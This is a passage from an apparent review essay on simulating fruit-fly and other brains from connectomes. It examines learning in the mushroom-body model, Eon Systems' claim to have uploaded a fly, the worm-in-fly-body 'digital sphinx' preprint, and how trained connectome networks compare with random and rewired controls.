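Minnick and colleagues also tested whether the copied mushroom body could support learning. In living flies, an odour activates a particular set of Kenyon cells. If punishment arrives at the same time, dopamine weakens the synapses from those cells to output neurons that promote approach. The fly then avoids the odour because the avoidance neurons outweigh the approach neurons.

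The group added a rule of this kind to 8,377 of the 15,523 connections between Kenyon cells and output neurons. Each connection keeps a trace of its Kenyon cell's recent spikes, and the trace fades with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. While a punishment signal is on, the connection weakens in proportion to this trace and to the firing of its output neuron. Six training episodes lowered the valence from 1.41 to −0.33, and the output rule turns the fly away when the valence is negative.

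Punishment without the odour worked almost as well at first, because of a feedback loop in the antennal lobe, the first processing stage for smell. Neurons that carry odour signals to the mushroom body excite local neurons, which excite them in return. In the model, once any input started this loop, it continued after the input stopped, and about two-thirds of the Kenyon cells kept firing. There were therefore always recently active cells for the learning rule to weaken, even without an odour.

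In living flies, the local neurons excite their neighbours largely through electrical synapses, which the connectome doesn't record. The model instead treated all of their chemical synapses as fully excitatory. The group reduced the output of these 105 neurons to 15% of its original strength. This was the largest value they tried that met a rule they had fixed in advance: an odour should activate between 3 and 15% of the Kenyon cells, and two different odours should not activate too many of the same ones.

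| Valence after training | Original network | Network with the reduced synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Odour with punishment | −0.33 | −0.53 |
| Punishment alone | −0.29 | 1.38 |
| No learning rule | 1.41 | 1.40 |

With this change, all 20 flies that received punishment alone still went to the source, and none of the 20 that received both did.

The learning also depended on how the group read the network's output. In an earlier version, the valence was the sum of all the output neurons' activity, which can't become negative, and 19 of 20 trained flies still reached the odour. When the group used the difference between approach and avoidance neurons but let punishment weaken connections throughout the mushroom body, the trained flies mostly wandered past the source. They turned away only when the group used the difference and also confined punishment to certain compartments. Both choices are reasonable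 because they follow findings in living flies, but they didn't come from the connectome.

The experiment is therefore best seen as a test of an existing theory of the mushroom body on its real wiring. The theory held once the group had reduced the synapses. The group imposed the punishment signal from outside instead of letting the network's own dopamine neurons produce it. The flies with a simulated body also had to learn about only one odour, which activated all the smell neurons. The group used only the network without a body to test how learning about one odour affects the response to another.

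### How much of this is cognition

Very little of this counts as cognition on the stricter view. Taste is the clearest case where the wiring itself combines two pieces of information, but a single artificial neuron with one positive and one negative input could do the same. The brain contributes even less to the simulated navigation.

The learned avoidance has a better claim, because it requires a simple kind of memory. The models don't plan a route, remember where a wall was, or remember a smell after it has gone. Activity does persist in the unmodified smell circuit, but it isn't a memory of the smell, because two different odours leave nearly the same cells most active.

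Living flies also change their behaviour with their internal state, so a hungry fly and a full one may respond differently to the same drop of sugar. The untrained networks have no equivalent of hunger, and their apparent decision to eat is closer to a reflex. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists hunger, arousal, mating, neuromodulators and recent experience among the influences that the 2024 model mostly lacks. It adds that Eon's results don't prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

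Even so, the fly models are the best evidence so far for the strong claim that copied structure can produce cognition by itself. They support a limited version of it, in which measured wiring and generic neurons are enough to connect the right sensations to the right movements. The Ir94e and bitter results also show that a copied circuit can work even if its builders don't understand it.

The repairs are less encouraging for the hybrid path. Minnick and colleagues knew the smell circuit was too active because other scientists had recorded Kenyon cells in living flies, and they knew to add the electrical link for a similar reason. Someone copying a less familiar circuit, such as a piece of human cortex, would have far fewer recordings to check it against and might not notice errors.

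## Simulated flies in bodies and games: what does the controlling

In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, hand-written rules steered the fly, and its body model supplied ready-made steps. Most of the simulated flies that became famous in 2026 relied even more on such rules and on the body model. Their movements can look very natural on video, but a simulated fly can move like that without any model of a brain.

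### Fly bodies without brains

Researchers have built two detailed virtual fly bodies, NeuroMechFly and flybody. Both run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how forces, joints and contact with the ground affect movement.

Pavan Ramdya's group at EPFL published NeuroMechFly in 2022. The current version has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The group replayed the recorded leg movements of living flies through the first version to estimate forces that nobody had measured. They also made it walk on the spot with coupled oscillators, which are simple programs that each repeat a cycle and adjust their timing to one another. In a standard version, the position of leg $i$ in its stepping cycle, $\theta_i$, changes according to

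$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = 2\pi\nu + w\sum_j \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i - \phi_{ij})$$

Here $\nu$ is the number of steps per second, $w$ is the strength of the coupling, and $\phi_{ij}$ is how far leg $j$ should be ahead of leg $i$. A walking fly typically swings three legs together while the other three stand, so $\phi_{ij}$ is zero for legs in the same group and half a cycle for legs in different groups. If two legs from different groups start almost in step, the sine terms push them apart until they differ by half a cycle. The equation produces a gait without any sensory input or decisions. A programmer can turn the body just by shortening the steps on one side.

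According to EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate*, the second version of NeuroMechFly can also see and smell through virtual eyes and antennae. The group showed it using these senses to navigate in a closed loop, without a connectome.

The other body, flybody, comes from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Its builders trained an artificial neural network to control it by reinforcement learning. The network produces movements, which score higher the more closely they match recordings of real flies, and training adjusts the network's connections to raise the score. The simulated fly can walk and fly along complicated routes, and it steers its flight by sight. In Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, Roman Vaxenburg, who led the project, compares the network to "a little brain", but nobody copied its wiring from a fly.

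### How Eon's fly works

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly looking for food. The fly walks, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on, and eats. Eon used the untrained model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 for the brain and NeuroMechFly for the body.

The company described the system in a technical post two days after its chief executive announced the result. Each cycle of the simulation has four steps:

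1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few neurons, most of them descending neurons, and translates their activity into commands.
4. Ready-made controllers move the body for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

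| Neurons the program reads | Command to the body |
|---|---|
| oDN1 | Walk forward, at a given speed |
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turn |
| Antennal descending neurons | Groom the antennae |
| MN9 | Feed |

The brain model therefore sends only a handful of numbers about 67 times a second, and the controllers turn them into coordinated movements of a body with 87 joints. For walking, Eon Systems used slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers that imitate real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord coordinates much of this movement, but the connectome Eon used doesn't include the nerve cord. A real fly also has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups.

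Eon compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a working system, but the car's movement reveals little about the driver, because a brick on the accelerator would also make the car go forward.

The brain model does carry signals from the dust-sensing neurons to the grooming neurons, and from the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9, along measured connections. Shiu and colleagues had already shown both pathways working in the model without a body, so the video added little evidence about them.

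It added even less about vision. Eon ran a separate model of the fly's visual system and fed its activity into the brain model, but described this activity as "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the glowing neurons beside the fly in the video show the activity of this visual model. If so, the neural activity that viewers see had little effect on the fly's behaviour. The brain model could activate escape neurons in response to an approaching object, but Eon hadn't yet given the body an escape behaviour.

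Finding food would be more impressive if the network itself made the fly walk toward it. In *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist who rebuilt part of the system at first thought that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the fly walk forward, which would have looked like a choice to approach food, but later concluded that it didn't. Eon's own account says that sweet tastes cause feeding, turning and slowing down near food, but doesn't mention that they make the fly start walking.

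### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

Eon's public claims went much further than its technical post. On 8 March, its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon's co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross called the system the first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces several behaviours. His announcement, which Human Progress reposted, attributed these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". That explanation is partly true of the choice to groom or feed, but not of the leg movements that made the video lifelike.

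The technical post was far more cautious. It described the fly as a demonstration and a research platform, and acknowledged that Eon had chosen the links between brain and body by hand and "somewhat arbitrarily". It also said that reproducing a wider range of behaviour would probably take more learning, more detailed links to the muscles, and more recordings of neural activity.

Several scientists objected in a Verge article, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, wanted Eon to compare the behaviour with real data on clearly defined measures, and added, "Also, the fly does not fly." Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, wanted a report detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said the model was "not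 even close" to capturing a whole fly brain because it lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. This is slightly too harsh, since the model includes rough estimates of both. But Nayebi was right that the motor system isn't a copy either.

Andregg had also cited "91% behavior accuracy", but neither Bates nor the article's writer could find an explanation of the figure. It matches the share of the brain model's predictions that were correct in the 2024 paper, before the model had a body, so it probably doesn't measure the behaviour of the fly in the video.

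Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes research on brain emulation, criticises the design of the demonstration. In what it calls a "puppet effect", the body's controllers can turn almost any input, even the output of a random-number generator, into something that looks like fly behaviour. The environment may also leave the fly only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation wants anyone who claims to have emulated a brain to check the activity inside the model as well as the behaviour, including whether its internal compass works like a real fly's and whether it carries the memories of a particular animal.

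When The Verge put the criticisms to Andregg, he stood by his claim. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he said. He described different levels of upload and compared the fly to a start-up's first usable product. He also said that he and his collaborators thought the fly was conscious in a limited sense, adding that it could smell, see and taste. But a program can respond to simulated smells and tastes without experiencing anything. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, was more restrained, telling The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

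Andregg has a point that copies can be better or worse, and nobody knows how much biological detail a good one needs. But if any model with some measured wiring counts as a partial upload, the 2024 brain model was already one, and so was Busbice's Lego robot with its worm network. Calling the Eon fly an upload also hides that its parts come from different animals. Eon is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is, which could make the idea of levels more useful. The fly doesn't meet the stricter definition of a whole brain emulation, because nobody has shown that it behaves as the particular fly whose brain was mapped would have.

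### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The most memorable response to Eon was *The digital sphinx*, a preprint in which Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They started the project in December 2025, before the video came out, and rushed to finish the preprint about two weeks after it. The journal eLife published the preprint with three public reviews in August 2026.

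The fly's body, the Janelia model, has 148 sensors for the angles and movements of its joints and trunk. The team mixed their readings at random and fed the results to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron normally responds to touch or to chemicals. The signals then spread through the worm's 302 neurons. The team set each connection's strength from its number of synapses and its sign from its transmitter, and didn't train any of the connections. A decoder, which is an artificial neural network, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs.

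The team trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning to make the legs follow the recorded movements of real flies. The resulting animal walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is biologically meaningless, and that realistic behaviour doesn't show that a brain model is realistic.

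A simplified example shows why the decoder could succeed. Suppose one joint has to swing back and forth as $\sin(\phi + 120°)$, where $\phi$ is the fly's position in its stepping cycle. Two motor neurons happen to rise and fall in the same rhythm, but with the wrong timing, as $\sin\phi$ and $\sin(\phi + 60°)$. The decoder can get the correct movement by subtracting the first signal from the second:

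$$\sin(\phi + 60°) - \sin\phi = \sin(\phi + 120°)$$

If different wiring changed the second signal to $\sin(\phi + 90°)$, the decoder could learn to multiply the two signals by −0.5 and 0.87 instead, and the joint would move in the same way. The method fails only if the two signals rise and fall at exactly the same or opposite times. So the network only has to produce signals that vary enough, and the wiring that produces them hardly matters.

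The rhythm can come from the legs. As the fly steps, its sensors send a repeating signal into the worm network, and Brunton and colleagues attribute the network's cyclic activity to this feedback. They argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but they didn't test one.

The reviewers' main complaint is that this test is missing. One reviewer suggests replacing the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome, or another simple system. Two reviewers point out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have helped generate a useful rhythm, in which case "meaningless" would be too strong. The feedback makes this explanation less necessary, but only a comparison with other networks could rule it out.

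A third reviewer suspects that the result depends on the behaviour being rhythmic, and that it would be harder to make a worm's connectome navigate by sight or act as a compass. That would limit the lesson, but it does little to defend the popular demonstrations, because much of what impresses people about them is the walking. The basic claim doesn't depend on the missing control, since it required only one example of a plainly wrong brain producing realistic walking, which the team built. The eLife editors judged the evidence for this claim to be solid.

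The experiment's method differs from Eon's, though. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts, while Eon's post describes hand-chosen links to controllers that had already learned to imitate flies. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that a random network might also produce a walking fly in Eon's system, and that Eon hadn't published enough detail to tell whether its model was better than a random one.

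The third reviewer also asks what Brunton and colleagues would have done if they hadn't known their model was absurd. Suppose they had used a fly's connectome and sensible sensory connections. *The digital sphinx* offers no way to tell from the trained model alone whether that model would have been meaningful. People who copy a brain are usually in this situation, since few would deliberately use the wrong animal's connectome.

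### Flies that play video games

The release of the MaleCNS connectome on 3 September 2026 prompted many home-made demonstrations. Two days later, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, announced that he had connected the complete map to a fly in the game Minecraft. Events in the game become inputs to the network, and the network's activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food. Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) describes the result as measured wiring combined with human-designed rules, not a copied mind.

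The software engineer Alex Wormuth used the same map for the shooting game Doom. Gizmodo (2026) quotes him as saying that each frame stimulates sensory neurons and that the program maps neural activity to the controls. When the player takes damage, the program also stimulates two dopamine cells. This can at most act as a punishment, because it happens only with damage, although HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes a learning system that rewards survival and punishes mistakes. The network also can't learn from the stimulation unless a rule changes its synapses in response. Wormuth's post announced that training was under way, which isn't evidence that the fly had learned.

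Other programmers had the fly play Beat Saber, a rhythm game in which the player slices blocks in time to music, and Super Mario 64. In the Mario demonstration, which Jessica Paquette built with AI-written code, Mario jumps around and repeatedly runs into walls. This poor performance isn't good evidence against the connectome, because fly brains have no circuit for Mario's controls. The programmer has to decide which neurons make Mario jump, and a bad choice could make even an excellent brain model play badly.

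The same freedom makes success hard to interpret. Most of the demonstrations whose source code Mineault could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber programmer said that the fly had trained too heavily on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. A system like this may have learned only a fixed sequence of movements for that song.

In other projects, the connectome mattered little because programmers had trained the connectome itself or, like Brunton's team, had trained a flexible controller on top of it. Mineault enjoyed the projects and thought some might lead to real science, but he thought that getting a sensorimotor loop to work through an intact connectome was still an unsolved research problem.

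*A real fly brain · in your browser · no install*, a hobby project, lets visitors make chosen neurons fire and watch the activity spread through the wiring until the fly walks. Its builders are unusually clear with visitors that the spread of activity comes from the connectome, but that they wrote the rhythm of the legs by hand.

### How to find the controller

Anyone who wants to know what controls a simulated animal can keep the body, the world and the interface fixed, and replace the brain model. Four runs would settle most of the disputes about these demonstrations:

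1. Send the body a constant signal in place of the brain's output. Whatever it still does comes from the body and its controllers.
2. Use a simple script. For Eon's fly, it could be: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.
3. Use a random network of the same size, and a rewired control made from the real connectome.
4. Put the original model and its replacements in situations that nobody used for training or adjustment.

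If the script does as well as the connectome, the task is too easy to show what the connectome contributes. The brain model might still be good, as the sugar pathway in Eon's fly probably is, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. In March 2026, outsiders could not run these comparisons on Eon's system because, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body.

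Freezing the interface works well when people wrote it by hand before seeing how any network performed. It can mislead when the interface has been learning. In the example with two motor neurons, the decoder learned to subtract one signal from the other. If a researcher kept that rule but used the different wiring, the joint would follow

$$\sin(\phi + 90°) - \sin\phi \approx 1.41\,\sin(\phi + 135°)$$

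The swing would be 41% too large and its timing would be off by 15 degrees, so the fly might stumble. The original wiring would then seem essential, even though a decoder trained on the new wiring could produce a perfect step. When the interface is trained, researchers should therefore also train a new one for each replacement network, using the same data and the same amount of training. In the digital sphinx, this second comparison is the one that would test whether a random network can do the worm's job.

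The new situations should be ones in which the possible controllers would act differently. For the Beat Saber fly, another song is enough, because a memorised sequence would miss the blocks. A good test for Eon's fly would be food that is both sweet and bitter. The simple script would feed because it detects sugar. Shiu and colleagues' brain model should hold back, as a living fly usually does, because its bitter-sensing neurons suppress MN9. The researchers would have to write the script before choosing the tests, because a programmer could easily add a line about bitterness afterwards.

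## Networks trained on measured brain wiring

An untrained connectome model depends on guesses for everything the wiring diagram leaves out. Training is another way to fill those gaps. The modeller keeps the brain's pattern of connections, gives the network a task, and uses an algorithm to adjust the connection strengths until the network does the task well.

The usual algorithm is gradient descent, which also trains ordinary artificial neural networks. It measures the network's error, $L$, works out how a small change in each strength would affect the error, and moves each strength a little in the direction that reduces it:

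$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} - \eta\, m_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the connectome contains that connection and 0 otherwise, so training can't create new connections.

Suppose neurons A, B and C are firing at levels 1, 2 and 4, and a fourth neuron should respond at level 3. Only A and B connect to it, each with a strength of 0.5, so it responds at 1.5. If $L$ is half the squared error and $\eta$ is 0.1, one training step raises A's strength to 0.65 and B's to 0.8, and the response rises to 2.25. C's signal would have been the most useful, but the mask blocks it. A rewired control might happen to include the connection from C and learn this task more easily. Any fixed wiring makes some tasks easier to learn and others harder.

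The better studies therefore compare several networks trained the same way: one with the measured brain wiring, a rewired control, a random network with the same numbers of neurons and connections, and a dense network, in which every unit connects to all units in the next layer or in the whole network.

### Predicting how a fly's visual neurons respond

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built the best-known trained connectome model to predict biology, not to make useful AI. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes their model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They pieced the wiring together from partial maps and repeated it across a grid of 721 columns, roughly one for each facet of the eye. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

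Neurons of the same type share their properties, which leaves only 734 numbers to learn: a time constant and a resting voltage for each type, and a strength per synapse for each of 604 kinds of connection. The task was to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction of movement at each point in a scene, from clips of an animated film. A small trained decoder converted the network's activity into the estimate. Unlike the decoder in *The digital sphinx*, it couldn't have estimated the flow without the network, because it received only one moment at a time and detecting motion requires comparing moments. An earlier model, *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model* (2018), had used the same approach to track objects.

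Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network without using any recordings of neurons, then compared them with the results of 26 experimental studies. Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening. The typical prediction across the 50 versions was right for all 32 cell types whose preference is known. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 neurons as detectors of moving bright and dark edges, respectively, and predicted that the cells feeding into them would not be sensitive to direction.

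The group then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network still predicted the preferences for bright and dark well, but it predicted direction poorly. Predictions were also poor when the network was trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect, and when all 37 excitatory types had to share the same properties. The last result suggests that the untrained whole-brain models, which treat every neuron as identical, may do well on short pathways but fail at a computation that depends on timing.

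Training on the task didn't fully determine how each cell type behaved, either. One subtype of T4 responds to upward motion in living flies. Some trained versions of the network reproduced this, some preferred downward motion, and some had no preference, yet their average task errors differed by only about 1% (5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively). A single measurement from a living fly could rule out the wrong versions, and doing so also corrected the predictions for two other cell types.

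This is encouraging for the hybrid path in one respect, because training found the mechanism, although the builders needed to know what the circuit was for. But the match with biology has limits. Living flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated brightness gradients, as if it were moving. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) predicted that at least 35 of the 50 trained versions would detect the same illusory motion. Only three did so for one orientation of the pattern, and a different three for the other.

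*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) used the same network to test whether fly wiring makes motion detection easier to learn, which the work described above did not test. An apparent head start from the fly wiring disappeared under stricter controls, but the test covered only the first ten steps of training.

### Walking with a fly's wiring

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the FlyWire connectome to control flybody, the virtual fly from Janelia. Unlike most trained connectome models, their model, FlyGM, keeps its connection strengths fixed at the signed synapse counts. Training adjusts each neuron's properties, the rule all neurons share for updating their activity, and the stages that feed in sensory input and produce commands for the body's 59 actuators.

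FlyGM first learned to imitate an ordinary dense network that could already control the body, then improved through reinforcement learning. It walked, turned and flew, though in flight a separate generator supplied the basic wingbeat. Jin and colleagues trained the other networks the same way and compared them on walking. The table shows how many degrees the body's orientation was off target.

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning about 400 degrees a second at 3 cm/s |
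|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Rewired control, all connections equal | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random network, all connections equal | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Dense network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The main comparison is between the first and third rows, where the real wiring's error on the sharp turn is 39% smaller. But the real network also had synapse counts and signs, which the rewired one lacked. Comparing the second row with the third is fairer, and the advantage on the sharp turn is then 19%. Jin and colleagues write that the connectome's benefit grows with task difficulty, but in the fairer comparison it is two to three degrees in all four conditions they tested, easy and hard.

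That is still a real advantage. FlyGM also did better than the dense network, which had more adjustable numbers, and it imitated its teacher more closely after fewer training steps than the other networks did. This is some of the best evidence for the weak claim, that copied structure helps a network learn.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from the brain's way of controlling walking. With all connections equal, the network has no inhibitory synapses, and no living fly could walk with a brain like that. Even the full version treats glutamate as excitatory, the assumption that stopped bitter taste from suppressing feeding in the model of Shiu and colleagues. The copied wiring may help because of something general about how signals get from the senses to the motor side. FlyGM also needs more memory and more computing per step than a dense controller to achieve its smaller error.

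### Addition and a hundred-word language

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, asked whether a fly's wiring helps with problems that flies never face. They built a network from the MaleCNS map and trained one strength for each of its 25.6 million connections, starting from random values. The network includes only which neurons connect, without synapse counts or transmitters. The input and output stages stay fixed so that the decoder can't learn to solve the tasks itself.

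The first task was to add two whole numbers whose sum is at most 100, which allows 5,151 problems. The network trained on 3,584 of them, and the researchers kept 792 for the final test. If 38 + 45 was in the test, 45 + 38 was not in the training set. Each digit activated its own fixed groups of neurons, and activity then spread for 64 steps. The most active of 101 output groups gave the answer.

Networks with the real wiring solved 92.8% of the test problems on average across four training runs, compared with 67.9% across eight runs on three rewired controls. Results varied a lot between runs, but the worst run with real wiring (78.8%) still beat the best rewired one (72.5%). The rewired networks had also learned roughly how addition works, since their wrong answers were off by only a little over 1 on average.

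The second task tied words to sensations. The group fed signals for two events on the fly's legs, such as strong pressure on the right middle leg followed by weak movement on the right front leg, into the map's leg sensory neurons. Given the question "What did I feel?", the network had to favour the correct description, in sentences built from a 100-word vocabulary. The test used pairs of sensations that had never appeared together in training.

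To score a test item, the group presented the two events in both orders and measured how probable the network found each of two descriptions. Suppose it gives these scores, where a higher (less negative) number means more probable:

| What happened | "Pressure before movement" | "Movement before pressure" |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure came first | −12 | −15 |
| Movement came first | −14 | −11 |

The item counts as correct because both true pairings, −12 and −11, score higher than both false ones. If the −14 were −11.5, the item would count as wrong, even though the network would still score the true description of each scene above the false one. Four random scores can fall in 24 orders, and the two true pairings take the top two places in four of them, so chance accuracy is 16.7%.

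The real wiring scored 61.6% and the rewired controls 44.2%, averaged over four choices of which neurons received the words and gave the answers. The real wiring scored higher with every choice, by 26 points for one and by 12 to 16 points for the other three. The group had settled its training methods using the choice with the largest gap, so other researchers would probably find gaps closer to the smaller ones. In another comparison using that same choice, the real wiring scored 71.4% and the best of 20 rewired controls scored 58.9%.

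Other checks show that the network relied at least partly on its sensory input. When the group replaced the sensations with those from a different test item, the score fell from 60.9% to 19.3%, close to chance. A separate test changed one detail of a scene at a time. The network adjusted its preferred description in 59% of cases when the detail was how long a sensation lasted, but in only 4% when it was how quickly the sensation began.

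The dense network is the weak point of the study. It had the same number of adjustable strengths but only 5,058 units, and it scored 8.7% on the language task, which is below chance. It failed to learn the task, most likely because the training set-up didn't suit it, so its score is very weak evidence of how a sensibly designed ordinary network would do. Cho and colleagues report no dense network for addition.

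Still, the comparison with rewired controls is strong evidence that something about the fly's wiring helps, beyond how many connections each neuron has. Two-way connections may be part of the explanation, since about 30% of connections in the real map have a partner running the other way, compared with 0.5% after shuffling. The real wiring also has longer routes from the senses to the outputs. A natural next experiment would use controls that preserve such properties, as Cho and colleagues suggest.

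### When shuffled brains see better

Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) found the opposite for vision in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, published the same month. They fed images into a model of the fly's eye and let the signals spread through the FlyWire connectome for three steps. They read the network's decision from the average activity of the Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. Training could weaken each connection or reverse its sign, but could not make it stronger than its synapse count.

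Telling blue from yellow was easy. The network with the real wiring scored 92% using its measured synapse counts, before the group trained them, and every trained network scored close to 100%. Telling circles from stars was much harder. The network with the real wiring scored 64%, where guessing would give 50%, and a network with freely shuffled connections scored 70%. The shuffled network was also better than the real wiring at judging which colour had more dots.

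The likely reason is that free shuffling creates many long connections, so activity reaches nearly the whole brain by the second step and the decision can draw on more neurons. In a living fly, long connections take up space and use energy. Correig-Fraga and colleagues therefore made other shuffled versions and concluded that the real wiring is the most accurate when total wiring length is the same.

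The group's results support only a narrower conclusion. In one version, they shuffled the connections freely and then deleted some until the total length matched the real brain's, and this network also outperformed the real one. The real wiring did better only than two versions that kept the distribution of connection lengths as well as the total. One of these changed only how many synapses each connection has, not which neurons connect. The group made just one network of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

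The result makes sense as biology, since the fly's brain had to evolve to work well and still fit in the fly's head. But a network running in software isn't constrained by the length of its connections in the same way, so an engineer who copies the fly's wiring could be copying a compromise that the network doesn't need.

This need not contradict Cho and colleagues. Their rewired controls preserved each neuron's number of inputs, while free shuffling here preserved only the number of outputs. Activity also had many more steps to spread through the language and addition networks. The effect of real wiring may depend on the task. Schmidgall, Schuman and Parsa (2022), in *Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks*, found something similar in the worm, whose movement circuit gave networks a strong advantage in learning to move but could hinder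 them in classifying images. They also found that the circuit's general statistics were useful even without the exact wiring.

### A larva that plays chess

In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the connectome of a fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, as a reservoir. The brain's wiring stayed fixed, and training adjusted only the stages that feed signals in and read answers out. The network reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 58% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. A network with a fixed random middle layer and the same number of trained connections reached 97% and 52%.

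That comparison did not include a rewired network as a control, so the advantage may have nothing to do with the larva's particular wiring. Two other results suggest that it contributes little. Accuracy on the photographs rose further when the group added neurons wired at random according to the larva's overall statistics. And with few training examples, feeding the pictures into 26 neurons involved in breathing worked better than feeding them into 29 involved in sight.

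The chess results sound more impressive, but the best one came from a system with other components besides the connectome. One version solved 59% of chess puzzles after training on 10,000 games and 63% after a million. Another reached 91.7%, higher than a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with 9 million adjustable numbers. This second version first passed the board through a trained image network with several layers, then searched six moves ahead, a method that chess programs have used for decades and that the transformer did not use. Yu and colleagues don't report how the same system performs with a random network in place of the larva's, so the 91.7% score is almost no evidence of what the connectome contributes.

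### A mouse cortex that needed training

Nobody has a complete connectome of a mouse, so the best trained model of mammalian cortex bases its wiring on statistics. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (Chen, Scherr and Maass, 2022) starts from an existing model of a patch of the mouse's main visual area. That existing model has 51,978 spiking neurons of 111 types, each fitted to recordings from a real cell. Its connections follow measured probabilities that depend on the two neurons' types and the distance between them.

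The researchers gave the network five tasks at once, including recognising digits, noticing when an image changes, and remembering whether more cues had appeared on the left or the right. Small groups of cells in one layer represented the possible answers, and the group that fired most determined the network's answer. Guessing would have averaged 42% accuracy.

| What the group trained | Average accuracy |
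|---|---|
| Nothing | about 42% |
| A readout from the small groups of answering cells | 53.7% |
| A readout from every neuron | 87.0% |
| The synapses inside the model | 94.3% |
| The synapses and a readout from every neuron | 98.1% |

This is close to an experiment that nobody ran on Blue Brain's simulated tissue. A circuit with realistic cells and realistic average wiring received visual input and a task, and it did nothing useful until training set its synapses. That counts against the strong claim that copied structure produces cognition by itself, at least when the copy consists of averages. A defender of the claim could reply that a real mouse's synapses contain what the animal has learned, which averaging would remove.

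The third row shows why results that rely on a trained readout need caution. A simple trained readout raised an unmodified network's accuracy from chance to 87%. Chen and colleagues point out that theory predicts this for any sufficiently large and varied network, which is why they preferred the small groups of cells.

The trained model's one clear advantage over convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, was that it coped much better with noise it hadn't met in training. It was also at least as accurate as mice on similar tasks, though the mice had to wait longer before responding. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (2026) describes a successor with about 67,000 neurons, whose connections draw on electron microscopy. The paper uses the same kind of optimisation to match the model to recordings from living mice, so the method is again being used to predict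 biology.

### How ordinary networks do on the same problems

A rewired control can show that the copied pattern matters, but not that copying it is worthwhile, because an engineer could instead use a network that isn't based on a connectome. Three of these tasks allow a rough comparison with such networks. Dhawan trained convolutional networks on the optic-flow task of Lappalainen and colleagues. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two standard image networks, LeNet and ResNet18.

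| Task | Brain-based wiring | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Optic flow (error; answering "no motion" gives 1,210) | Fly visual system: 1,133 | Convolutional, same number of parameters: 1,099; about 120 times as many: 1,029 |
| Handwritten digits | Fly larva: 98%; mouse cortex: 92.1% | LeNet: 98.6%; ResNet18: 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fly larva: 58% | LeNet: 70.9%; ResNet18: 83.4% |

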